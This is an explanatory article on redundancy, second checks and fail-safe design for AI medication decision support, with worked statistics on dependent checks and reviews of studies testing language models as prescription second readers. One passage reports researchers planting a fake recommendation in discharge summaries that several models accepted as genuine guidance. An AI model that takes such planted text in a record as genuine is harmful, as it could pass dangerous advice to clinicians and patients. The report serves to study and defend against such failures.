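# Redundancy and Fail-Safe Design for AI Decision Support in Medication Management

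## Medication management, AI advice and the ways it fails

Medication management means choosing a drug for a patient, getting the right dose to that patient and checking the drug's effects. Mistakes are common. Pharmacy Times' *The Safety Net* (2026) reports that medication-related harm, which includes adverse reactions as well as errors, affects one patient in 30, and that more than a quarter of this harm is severe or life-threatening.

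Hospitals and pharmacies have long used software that applies fixed rules to catch such mistakes. AI decision support is newer, and uses machine learning or a language model (a system that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) to advise on medication decisions. These systems now propose doses and screen orders, and in one US state they renew prescriptions. Some of their advice could injure or kill a patient, so they need other checks. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one way to catch or prevent the same error. A familiar form is the second reader, a person or system that reviews a decision another has made or proposed. A second reader adds less if it tends to fail on the same orders as the first check.

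### One order, from prescription to monitoring

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man weighing 80 kg has a blood clot in his leg and severe kidney impairment. His physician wants to give him enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting). The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, which for him would be 80 mg twice a day. Because the kidneys clear the drug, a patient with severe kidney impairment should get that dose only once a day.

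Before entering a prescription in the electronic record, the physician may consult a language-model tool. The best known is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes an answer with citations. Its maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). AI can also help compile the list of drugs the patient already takes, which staff have to piece together from his memory and his family doctor's records. This process is prone to error. In *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, Yun and van Zundert (2026) cite a study of 58 units in which 47% of patients had a medication error when they moved between care settings, most often the accidental loss of a long-term drug. They propose that generative AI draft the list and a human finalize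 it.

A pharmacist then verifies the order as a second check. Pharmacy software first applies rules on allergies, interactions, duplicate drugs and dose limits. If a rule triggers an alert, the pharmacist has to judge whether it matters for this patient, weigh the risk against the benefit, and call the prescriber with a specific alternative if it does, according to Pharmacy Times. Some machine learning models filter these alerts by learning from the ones clinicians accepted in the past and suppressing those that look unimportant. Most of the evidence for such filters comes from simulations, as Yun and van Zundert point out, and a filter can suppress a genuine alert.

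Next the pharmacy dispenses the syringes, and a nurse confirms the patient's identity and injects the drug. At these two stages, barcode scanners and staff checks matter more than AI advice, and few safeguards remain to catch an error once the nurse has the syringe.

Monitoring, the last stage, tracks blood counts, kidney function and signs of bleeding. Predictive models have an established use here. One of them, eCARTv5, estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest from routine observations. Yun and van Zundert treat such models as a secondary defence, since a patient may get worse after a wrong dose that every earlier check missed. By then the drug is already in the body, and the alert helps only if someone responds in time.

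Counts of errors by stage depend heavily on how researchers look for them. *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), takes its figures from two 1995 studies. Ordering accounted for 39–49% of errors, administration for 26–38%, and transcription and dispensing for 11–14% or less each. Electronic records have since prevented some ordering and transcription errors, according to AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, but errors still occur at those stages and administration errors remain frequent. In order-entry data from intensive care, prescribing still accounts for 63.6% of events, but Yun and van Zundert consider that figure an artefact because electronic orders leave an audit trail, which bedside injections often lack. Disguised observers in one Tehran unit found more errors in administration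 (9.8%) than in prescribing (6.8%).

Voluntary incident reports are an even worse measure. They recorded as few as 0.02 errors per patient-day, while direct observation found 0.95. A hospital that judged its AI tool by incident reports alone would miss nearly all errors.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

All three kinds of software can use the same screen, but they fail differently. A fixed rule for the man with the clot might show a warning if kidney function is below a set value and the order is for enoxaparin twice a day. Anyone can inspect the rule, and the same order always produces the same result. But the rule covers only what its writers foresaw, and it can't account for a physician deliberately managing an interaction.

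A predictive model uses patterns in past records to produce a number, such as the probability that an order is wrong. Staff choose the threshold at which the number triggers an alert. The reasons behind the number are often hidden, and clinicians tend to reject unexplained alerts.

Language models take any question in ordinary words and answer in prose, with reasons, but their answers are unstable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 reconstructed consultations between generalist physicians and specialists, then altered details that should not have changed the advice. Every model they tested did worse on the altered cases.

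Sensitivity is the share of wrong orders that a check flags, and specificity is the share of correct orders that it leaves alone. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* estimates that 7% of prescriptions contain an error. At that rate, a pharmacy that receives 1,000 orders would receive 70 wrong ones. A check with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 56 of them and miss 14. If its specificity is 90%, it would also flag 93 of the 930 correct orders, so 93 of the pharmacist's 149 alerts would be false.

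That arithmetic partly explains why pharmacists may override between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts as inconsequential, according to figures Pharmacy Times cites. Raising the alert threshold would result in fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Free-text advice is harder to reduce to a flag, so studies of language models mostly count errors in the answers.

### Four ways the advice can fail

The obvious failure is wrong advice. A physician might ask for the enoxaparin dose and get double the correct figure. In one actual test on a patient with raised pressure in the skull, a language model recommended 250 mL of 23.4% saline, when clinicians typically give 30 mL.

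A missed hazard is harder to see. For example, the tool may answer "1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours", which is right for most patients, without mentioning kidney function. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The cases covered all kinds of management, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, so the figure does not apply directly to dosing. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately, also found more harm from omissions in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.09 for statements and 1.13 for omissions. A test that scored only statements would have ranked it among the safest models.

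A tool that works perfectly can still give a wrong answer if its data are wrong. Suppose someone typed the man's weight in pounds, 176, into a field meant for kilograms. The software would multiply correctly and propose 176 mg instead of 80 mg. A second check that reads the same field will miss the error. Language models can also be misled by false statements in the text of the record. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, added a single fake recommendation to real discharge summaries and gave them to nine models. Several treated the falsehood as genuine guidance.

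The remaining failure is that the tool gives no answer, either because it declines the question or because the network is down. Declining is sometimes correct. One of the control cases in *IatroBench* is a request for a specific insulin dose without the patient's correction factor (how far one unit lowers the blood sugar), so a model that supplied a dose would be guessing. Even so, across the six control cases the models scored 1.15 for omission harm, above the benchmark's target of 1, so a cautious reply can still leave out something the patient needs. If the software normally issues warnings, a clinician may also take the absence of one as approval. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or its silence without adequate scrutiny.

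### What OpenEvidence got wrong

Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a study of OpenEvidence in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* in 2026. They reviewed the existing literature on the tool and asked it specific drug-therapy questions, according to *Article of Interest* (2026), a librarians' notice of the paper. OpenEvidence made dosing mistakes with a heart medication, and the UW School of Pharmacy reports a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

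The miscarriage answer is arguably the more instructive of the two. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations, found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but that its accuracy varied in complex cases. A physician who checks only that the cited paper exists will be reassured but may still be misled about what it shows.

Questions of this kind can show that an error occurs, but they give little indication of how often. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises two other studies that scored AI tools on sets of questions. Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. OpenEvidence scored highest, at 17.82 out of 25, but every chatbot scored below the pharmacists. Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools how to start long-acting antipsychotic injections and what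 to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence got 95% right, with one wrong answer, which implies about 20 queries. ChatGPT got 40% right. Most of the tools' errors concerned missed doses.

These samples are small, and accuracy on one class of injection is not evidence of accuracy on heart drugs. Still, the results suggest that a tool built on medical sources is more accurate than a general chatbot. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity, a clinical AI company, makes a similar claim for its own dose-verification tool. Doximity tested its own product against rivals, so its claim deserves little weight until someone independent repeats the test.

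### Regimens written by the models of 2023

Writing the whole drug list for a very sick patient is harder than answering a question. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on this task in autumn 2023. Newer models have since superseded all four, so the error rates below should not be read as current.

The team wrote eight intensive-care cases. They used one, with a sample answer, as an example in the prompt and tested the models on the other seven. Seven critical-care pharmacists each reviewed every regimen without knowing which model had produced it, giving 49 reviews per model. For each drug, they chose "continue" or "discontinue" and gave a reason. They also recorded whether each regimen contained at least one life-threatening recommendation.

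| Model | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation (of 49) | Cases in which at least one pharmacist reported one (of 7) | Average share of drugs continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 (16.3%) | 3 | 67.3% |
| Llama-2-70b | 14 (28.6%) | 6 | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 (38.8%) | 7 | 59.7% |
| Claude-2 | 28 (57.1%) | 7 | 54.6% |

The abstract describes the range of 16.3% to 57.1% as a share of regimens, but it is a share of reviews. Expert second readers often disagreed about the same regimen. All eight reports of a life-threatening GPT-4 regimen came from three cases. Those cases received 21 reviews in total, so in 13 reviews the pharmacist saw nothing life-threatening in a regimen that a colleague considered potentially lethal.

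The median error count was 4.1 to 6.9 per regimen, but most of these errors were cases of "therapy optimization", where a drug was not the best choice, though not necessarily harmful. Overt errors were much rarer, with a median of one to four per pharmacist across all seven cases.

Some of the mistakes in this study were still alarming, including the 250 mL of concentrated saline. The models also struggled to adjust doses for poor kidney function, proposed giving an oral medicine intravenously, and copied drugs from the current list with no clear reason for the patient to be on them. The study ran each case only once, so it could not measure how much a model's answers would vary between runs.

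The closest figures for recent systems come from Wu and colleagues, who found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Their cases were outpatient consultations and covered far more than drugs, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much the models have improved.

### Why withholding the dose is not always safe

A fail-safe system is designed so that a failure leaves it in the state that does the least harm. Railway signals are the textbook example. When the power fails, the signal turns red and the train stops, which works because a stopped train is usually harmless.

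The medical equivalent seems to be withholding the drug whenever the software is unsure or broken, and for many medicines that is right. A patient who misses a day of a cholesterol-lowering statin loses very little, and a nurse who withholds an opioid from a patient already too drowsy to wake may save a life.

Insulin is different because both too little and too much can kill. A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost none, and without injections can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so. An overdose can kill faster, by driving blood sugar too low. The man with the clot faces similar risks. A double dose of enoxaparin may make him bleed, while missed doses may let the clot grow or travel to his lungs. Yun and van Zundert list insulin and anticoagulants among the high-alert medications, a group that accounts for 38% of all reported medication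 errors in their review.

The safe course doesn't depend on the drug alone either. If the same man starts to bleed, or is due for surgery in an hour, withholding his enoxaparin becomes the safe course. The length of the delay also matters, since a dose that can wait three hours for a pharmacist may not be able to wait until morning.

Inaction carries risk in general practice as well. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser that never recommended anything, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any AI system they tested. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the AI systems, because no physician would do nothing for every patient. It still shows that designers can't assume giving no recommendation is a safe default.

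Where neither giving nor withholding a drug is safe by default, the design needs a fallback, which is a procedure or simpler mode that takes over when the normal system is unavailable or withdrawn. For insulin, this might be a paper protocol that sets the dose from bedside glucose readings and names a physician to call when the readings fall outside its range. The hospital has to write the protocol before the software fails, because a nurse with an insulin dose due has no time to work one out.

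## How much risk a second check removes

A fallback protects patients while the software is down. The rest of the time, hospitals rely mostly on a second check to catch errors the first one missed. The benefit of the second check depends on how accurate each check is and how often both miss errors in the same orders. Neither check's own record shows this overlap, which can change the number of errors that get through by a factor of ten.

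### Multiplying two miss rates

Suppose a pharmacy receives 10,000 orders, and 500 of them are wrong. Software screens every order and misses 45% of the wrong ones. A pharmacist then reviews every order. Without the software, the pharmacist would miss 10% of the wrong ones. These figures are illustrative.

The software lets 225 wrong orders through. To harm a patient, an error has to get past the pharmacist too, so the figure that matters is the pharmacist's miss rate on those 225. If A is the software and B is the pharmacist, then

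P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

This holds for any two checks. The last term can be replaced with the pharmacist's ordinary miss rate only if the checks are independent, meaning that the pharmacist is no more likely to miss an error the software missed than one it caught. In that case, both checks would miss 45% × 10% = 4.5% of the errors, or about 23 of the 500.

That is unlikely even if the pharmacist never sees the software's result, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Almost any checker should catch a tenfold overdose, but the software and the pharmacist may both miss a normal dose ordered for a patient whose kidneys failed yesterday. Suppose 400 of the wrong orders are easy to spot and 100 are hard. The software misses 35% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones, for a total of 225, as before. The pharmacist misses 2.5% of the easy ones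 and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 50, or 10%, as before. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 38 errors will get past both, nearly all of them hard to spot.

Hospitals call a second check an "independent double check" when the second checker doesn't know the first checker's result. This prevents one checker from copying the other, but the checks may still not be statistically independent, because both checkers may find the same errors hard to catch.

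### Five levels of dependence

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a widely used way to allow for dependence. It comes from nuclear power, where operators often check one another's work. Swain and Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP sorts dependence into five levels and has a formula for each. In the formulas, N is the miss rate the second checker would have if the first check had no influence.

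| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after the first has missed | With N = 10% | Errors that pass both checks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 23 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 33 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 51 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 124 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 225 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) show that the formulas are all versions of a single one. The second checker's chance of missing an error that the first checker missed is a + (1 − a)N, where N is the second checker's usual miss rate and a is the degree of dependence (5% for low, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high). One way to read this is that the second checker is certain to miss a share a of the errors that got past the first, and misses the rest at the usual rate.

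Dependence between the two checks limits what a better second checker can achieve. Suppose training cuts the pharmacist's own miss rate from 10% to 1%. If the checks are independent, the errors that get through fall from 23 to about 2. They fall only from 33 to 13 at low dependence, and from 124 to 114 at high dependence. A hospital with high dependence would do better to spend its money on making the two checks less alike.

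A draft of the handbook, which the NRC (the US nuclear regulator) released for public comment in 1980, uses a tax return to explain the levels of dependence. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again the same way, the two attempts are highly dependent. If they add from the bottom up the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. After 24 hours the arithmetic is essentially a fresh attempt, but waiting helps much less if the person misread an ambiguous instruction. If a client gives a tax firm a false but believable list of expenses, the firm can't catch the error, however good its accountants are.

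A pharmacist who repeats the prescriber's multiplication may make the same mistake, and one who starts from a wrong weight in the record can get the wrong dose even with correct arithmetic. The draft advises analysts to assume more dependence between two tasks when they are close together in time or place, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. It also advises analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher one.

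Boring, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that errors on two tasks are dependent because the same conditions affect both tasks, not because one error causes the other. In a hospital, these conditions might include a confusing screen or a short-staffed night shift. If he is right, fixing the screen may help more than adding another checker on the same shift.

If the pharmacist misses 10% of all 500 wrong orders, no more than 50 can get past both checks. The table's larger figures, 124 and 225, are possible only if working after the software makes the pharmacist miss more of them. That can happen in a primed check, where the second checker has already seen the first result. A pharmacist who would catch nine errors in ten when working alone may barely look at an order that the software has approved.

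If two programs run separately and keep their measured miss rates of 45% and 10%, together they will miss at most 50 of 500 errors. They would miss about 23 if their misses were independent, and could miss fewer if one is good at catching the errors the other tends to miss. THERP leaves out this negative dependence, which it considers rare in nuclear plants, but a hospital choosing a second check should look for it.

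The values are also open to question, and the draft calls them interim. It describes two rejected alternatives. Setting low dependence at about 25% left too large a gap between zero and low dependence, and a logarithmic scale made joint errors seem implausibly rare. The final values were chosen because they gave believable answers. Yang and Park complain that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data came in.

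Still, the draft's warning against assuming independence seems sound. According to the draft, when one person checks another's work, it is "most unusual" for the joint error rate to be simply the square of the individual rate.

### False alarms and voting rules

A second check will also wrongly flag some correct orders. At 90% specificity, a pharmacist who reviews all 10,000 orders will raise 950 false alarms alongside 450 true ones, so only about 32% of the alarms will be right. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the checker is.

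This causes a problem when checks run in series. Suppose the software also has 90% specificity, and the pharmacist reviews only the orders it has passed. Errors are rarer among these orders, at 225 in 8,775. Even if the two checks are independent, only 19% of the pharmacist's alarms will be right, and only 11% if they are highly dependent. Prescribers may stop listening carefully if four in five calls concern correct orders.

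If both checks cover every order, the pharmacy has to decide how to combine their results. The table below assumes that the checks are independent and that each has 90% specificity. The vote among three checks adds a second program that misses 20% of errors.

| Rule | Errors missed (of 500) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 225 | 950 | 22% |
| Pharmacist alone | 50 | 950 | 32% |
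| Flag if either objects | 23 | 1,805 | 21% |
| Flag if both object | 253 | 95 | 72% |
| Flag if two of three object | 69 | 266 | 62% |

Flagging an order if either the pharmacist or the software objects catches about 27 more errors than the pharmacist alone, but adds 855 false alarms. That is roughly 31 false alarms for each extra error caught, which may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but not for a mild skin cream. Requiring both to object removes most of the false alarms, but misses more errors than the software does alone. It makes little sense as a safety measure unless there are so many alarms that staff ignore them.

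The two-out-of-three vote is a better compromise. It misses 69 errors, compared with the pharmacist's 50, but raises less than a third as many false alarms. It requires running three checks on every order.

All of these results would change if the checks were not independent. The "either" rule is less useful when both checkers miss the same errors, because it relies on one catching what the other misses. If they also flag the same unusual but correct doses, the "either" rule would raise fewer than 1,805 false alarms, and the "both" rule more than 95. A vote among three checks gives no protection if they all use the same wrong patient weight, because all three will pass the overdose.

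When two checks disagree, there is no majority, so the system needs a rule for what to do. Knight and Leveson describe two such rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could still land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed.

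The pharmacy equivalent is to hold the order until a person settles the disagreement. This works for a drug that can wait, but is riskier for insulin. The rule also gave the aircraft and the railway no protection if both programs made the same mistake.

### Failures with a shared cause

A wrong weight in the record can produce a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once. Suppose 20 of the 500 wrong orders result from wrong weights, and the software and the pharmacist both rely on the record, so neither can catch those 20. Of the other 480, the software misses 205 and the pharmacist misses 30, so their overall miss rates are still 45% and 10%. If those other misses are independent, about 13 errors get past both, for a total of 33, the same total that THERP's low-dependence level gives. A third check that used the same weight would still miss all 20 weight errors,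 though it might catch most of the 13.

For equipment, engineers often use the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it as splitting a component's failure rate in two, with a share β for common causes and the rest for random failures. If two identical components each fail with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The term βQ is the chance that a common cause makes both checks fail. The squared term is the chance that both fail at the same time for separate reasons.

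For example, a hospital might run its dose-checking software on two servers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. But they may share a power supply and receive the same faulty update at the same time. If β is 10%, both will be down at once for about nine and a half hours a year. Adding a third identical server would only cut this to a little under nine hours, because almost all the remaining downtime comes from shared failures (the βQ term). Separate power supplies and staggered updates would help more.

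The formula is simple because it assumes that a common cause disables either every component or none. With three or more components, one cause may disable two but not the rest, and engineers have more elaborate models for that. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures or with a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508, which bases the estimate on answers about a system's design and operation.

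The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, counts only dependencies that a plant's risk model doesn't represent explicitly. This rule makes sense for hospitals too. An analyst who knows that two checks share a weight field should put that field in the model and keep β for causes that nobody has identified.

People can also introduce common-cause failures. The draft THERP handbook gives the example of a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If each calibration had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, all three would go wrong about once in a million times. But the technician has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment incorrectly, which would affect all three calibrations. The handbook estimates that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. All three instruments would then end up wrong about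 once in a thousand times, a thousand times more often than if the errors were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming rests on the hope that separate teams, working from scratch, will make different mistakes. Several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Researchers proposed it in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The cost of writing everything several times limited its use, but language models now write code so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

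Knight and Leveson published their test of the independence assumption in 1986. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, which differed between programs so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

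The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, far too many to be chance, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some programs shared faults because their programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 37 times as a result, and another program with the same fault failed every time it did. The researchers thought the students had made similar mistakes because parts of the problem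 were difficult, not because of the specification. Pharmacists and software could also make similar mistakes with an obscure dosing exception.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it used student programmers and a casual development process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said they had found very few identical faults in their own study of six programs.

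Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can still make two programs fail on the same case. A voting system depends on programs not failing together, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the six-program study had tested for this.

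Their most persuasive reply was that another group had reached the same result. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. That makes it hard to blame the finding on one careless experiment. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, argues that extra versions help only to the degree that design faults show up as independent failures.

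The critics had a point about scale. The programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other applications. They also never claimed that voting was useless. By the figures in their reply, a single program failed on about 700 cases per million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one case per million, so an engineer who simply multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

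### Measuring the overlap

A hospital can't use these formulas to find out how dependent its own two checks are, because THERP requires an analyst to choose the level of dependence and the beta-factor model requires a value for β. The NRC draft acknowledges this limitation and recommends replacing the model, when possible, with real data on how often the second check fails after the first has failed.

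Yang and Park show how to get the degree of dependence from such data. If the first check missed w errors, and the second check missed m of those, then

a = (m − wN) / [w(1 − N)]

This gives about 7% for the mixture of easy and hard orders described earlier, where about 38 of 225 errors got past both checks. That is slightly above THERP's low level.

Researchers tried the method on students running a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, which suggests that no single level fits every pair. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. The researchers also had to assume a value for N, which they set at 0.1%, because the failure rates in the experiment might already include some dependence. This choice can change the estimates a lot. For one pair they estimated 53%, but the later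 action in that pair failed about a third of the time overall. Setting N to a third would lower the estimate to 30%.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent where they must be extraordinarily rare, as in aircraft software. Pharmacies have an advantage here because prescribing errors are common, and a hospital can plant harmless fake errors to see which ones get past its checks.

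The hospital would need to plant many errors, however. If it planted 40 in the illustrative pharmacy, the software would miss about 18. The pharmacist would then miss about two of those if the checks were independent, three at low dependence and ten at high dependence. Forty errors might therefore be enough to detect high dependence, but not to distinguish low dependence from none. By a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power), that would take nearly 400 errors that the software has missed, and so more than 850 planted ones. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. If most were obvious, such as tenfold overdoses, both checks would catch nearly all of them, and the test would provide little information about the hard cases that both are most likely to miss.

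## AI as the second reader of prescriptions

A pharmacy can have a language model read each prescription after the physician writes it and before the pharmacist approves it. The model compares the order with the patient's details and flags anything that looks wrong. The pharmacist then decides what to do about each flag.

Suppose the physician treating the man with the clot orders 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day. If the model has access to his kidney results, it should flag the order and suggest giving the dose once a day. The pharmacist can accept the flag and call the physician, propose a different change, or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. The pharmacist can also object to an order the model did not flag.

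When the pharmacist sees the model's result while reading the order, the pharmacist's review becomes a primed check. The benefit depends on how many wrong orders the model flags and how well the pharmacist tells true flags from false ones. It also depends on how carefully the pharmacist reads unflagged orders, which researchers know much less about.

### Six pharmacists and 91 errors

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this arrangement in Singapore on invented cases. They wrote 40 vignettes, each with a clinical note and a list of prescribed drugs, and inserted 91 errors adapted from ones that pharmacists at their hospital had reported. The cases covered 16 specialties and were complicated, with a median of 13 medication orders per patient. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians judged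 that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

The team first compared five language models, all since superseded, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents, here the hospital's own drug monographs and dosing guidelines, and adds them to the model's prompt. This helped the other four models, but Claude scored 51% without the documents and 49% with them.

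The main experiment compared the model alone, pharmacists alone, and pharmacists who could see the model's output. Six pharmacists took part, four of them with two to five years of experience. Each reviewed seven or eight vignettes with the model's output and a different seven or eight without it, at least a day apart. An answer counted as accurate only if it identified the right order, proposed an acceptable fix and posed no significant risk to the patient.

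Pharmacists working alone were accurate on 46% of the errors, and those with the model on 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52% and pharmacists with the model caught 66%, about one and a half times what pharmacists managed alone. The extra detections did not come from raising more objections indiscriminately, since 57% of the problems that pharmacists reported with the model were real, compared with 52% without it. (The abstract gives the F1 score, which combines this share with the share of errors found, as 0.59, and the results section gives it as 0.49. The paper's own formula gives 0.59.)

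However, the difference between the three arms was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the arms were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear by chance 38% of the time. The study doesn't establish a benefit, but it could easily have missed a real one because each arm had only 42 to 48 reviews (six pharmacists reading seven or eight vignettes each).

For dosing errors, by contrast, accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. This was the only category in which pharmacists did worse with help. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model learned from general text rather than up-to-date dosing guidelines. They compare the result with a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. A pharmacist who would have found the right dose alone may have accepted the model's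 wrong one instead. The drop is based on even fewer reviews than the overall gain, so it may also be due to chance, but a hospital would be unwise to ignore it because wrong doses are among the most common errors.

Another problem is that the test errors came from pharmacists' own reports, so they were all of a kind that some pharmacist had caught. The test was therefore unlikely to include the errors that pharmacists routinely overlook, where a second reader could help most.

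### Two junior pharmacists and 213 real prescriptions

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the Singapore study as showing a significant gain, but that study's p-value doesn't support this. The paper's own result is much clearer. It used a random sample of 213 outpatient prescriptions from a teaching hospital in China. Two supervising pharmacists who had seen none of the paper's other results judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty. Two junior pharmacists, with one or two years of experience, then reviewed the prescriptions in two rounds, two weeks apart. For each prescription, one of them worked unaided and the other used AI.

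The model was Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on the hospital's own server, so no patient data had to leave the building. For each drug on a prescription, the software used the drug's code to find its package insert in a database and added the relevant text to the prompt. If the software found no match, it failed safe by warning the pharmacist to check that drug by hand. Adding the inserts cut the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%.

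| Reader | Faulty prescriptions caught (of 62) | Correct prescriptions flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 (55%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| AI alone | 62 (100%) | 15 (9.9%) |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 (98%) | 5 (3.3%) |

With AI, the pharmacists caught every faulty prescription they had caught without it, plus 27 they had missed. Their average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 minutes. The 1.12 minutes excludes the 15 to 30 seconds the model took for each prescription, because the researchers had run it beforehand.

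The AI raised 77 alerts. Pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false ones and accepted the other five. They also overrode one true alert, and the faulty prescription it flagged was the only one they missed.

The pharmacists' judgement was probably better than these figures suggest. The experts later rechecked the prescriptions that they had passed but a pharmacist or the AI had flagged, and decided that three were faulty after all. The pharmacists using AI had objected to all three, so these must be among the five "false" alarms they accepted. On the revised count, they accepted only two of 12 false alarms. This second judgement may be biased, because the experts knew who had flagged what, but it suggests that even an expert panel misses errors.

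The experiment could not test what pharmacists do when the AI misses an error, because the AI flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions. Yang and Park's formula for the degree of dependence cannot be used here either, because it divides by the number of errors the first check missed, which is zero. With only 62 faulty prescriptions tested, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from 94.2% to 100%, so it might still miss as many as one faulty prescription in 17.

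The sample was also narrow. Fifty-one of the faulty prescriptions had a drug that did not fit the recorded diagnosis, 11 had the wrong dosage and five duplicated a treatment (some had more than one problem). None had a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The model had no access to kidney function, allergies or earlier prescriptions. It would have had no basis for flagging enoxaparin twice a day for the man with the clot unless the recorded diagnosis mentioned his kidney disease.

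Interactions may be a particular weakness, since they accounted for eight of the ten false statements the model still made with the package inserts. *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'* (Paola, 2026) reports on a review of research into AI for finding interactions. The review concluded that the technology was still at an "early stage" of readiness for practice.

Other hospitals would probably see a smaller benefit. These pharmacists missed 45% of faulty prescriptions when working alone, and more experienced pharmacists might gain less. Errors were also unusually common in the sample, at a rate of 29%. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 80% of the model's alerts were right at that rate, but only about 35% would be right at an error rate of 5%.

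### How models score on prescription tests

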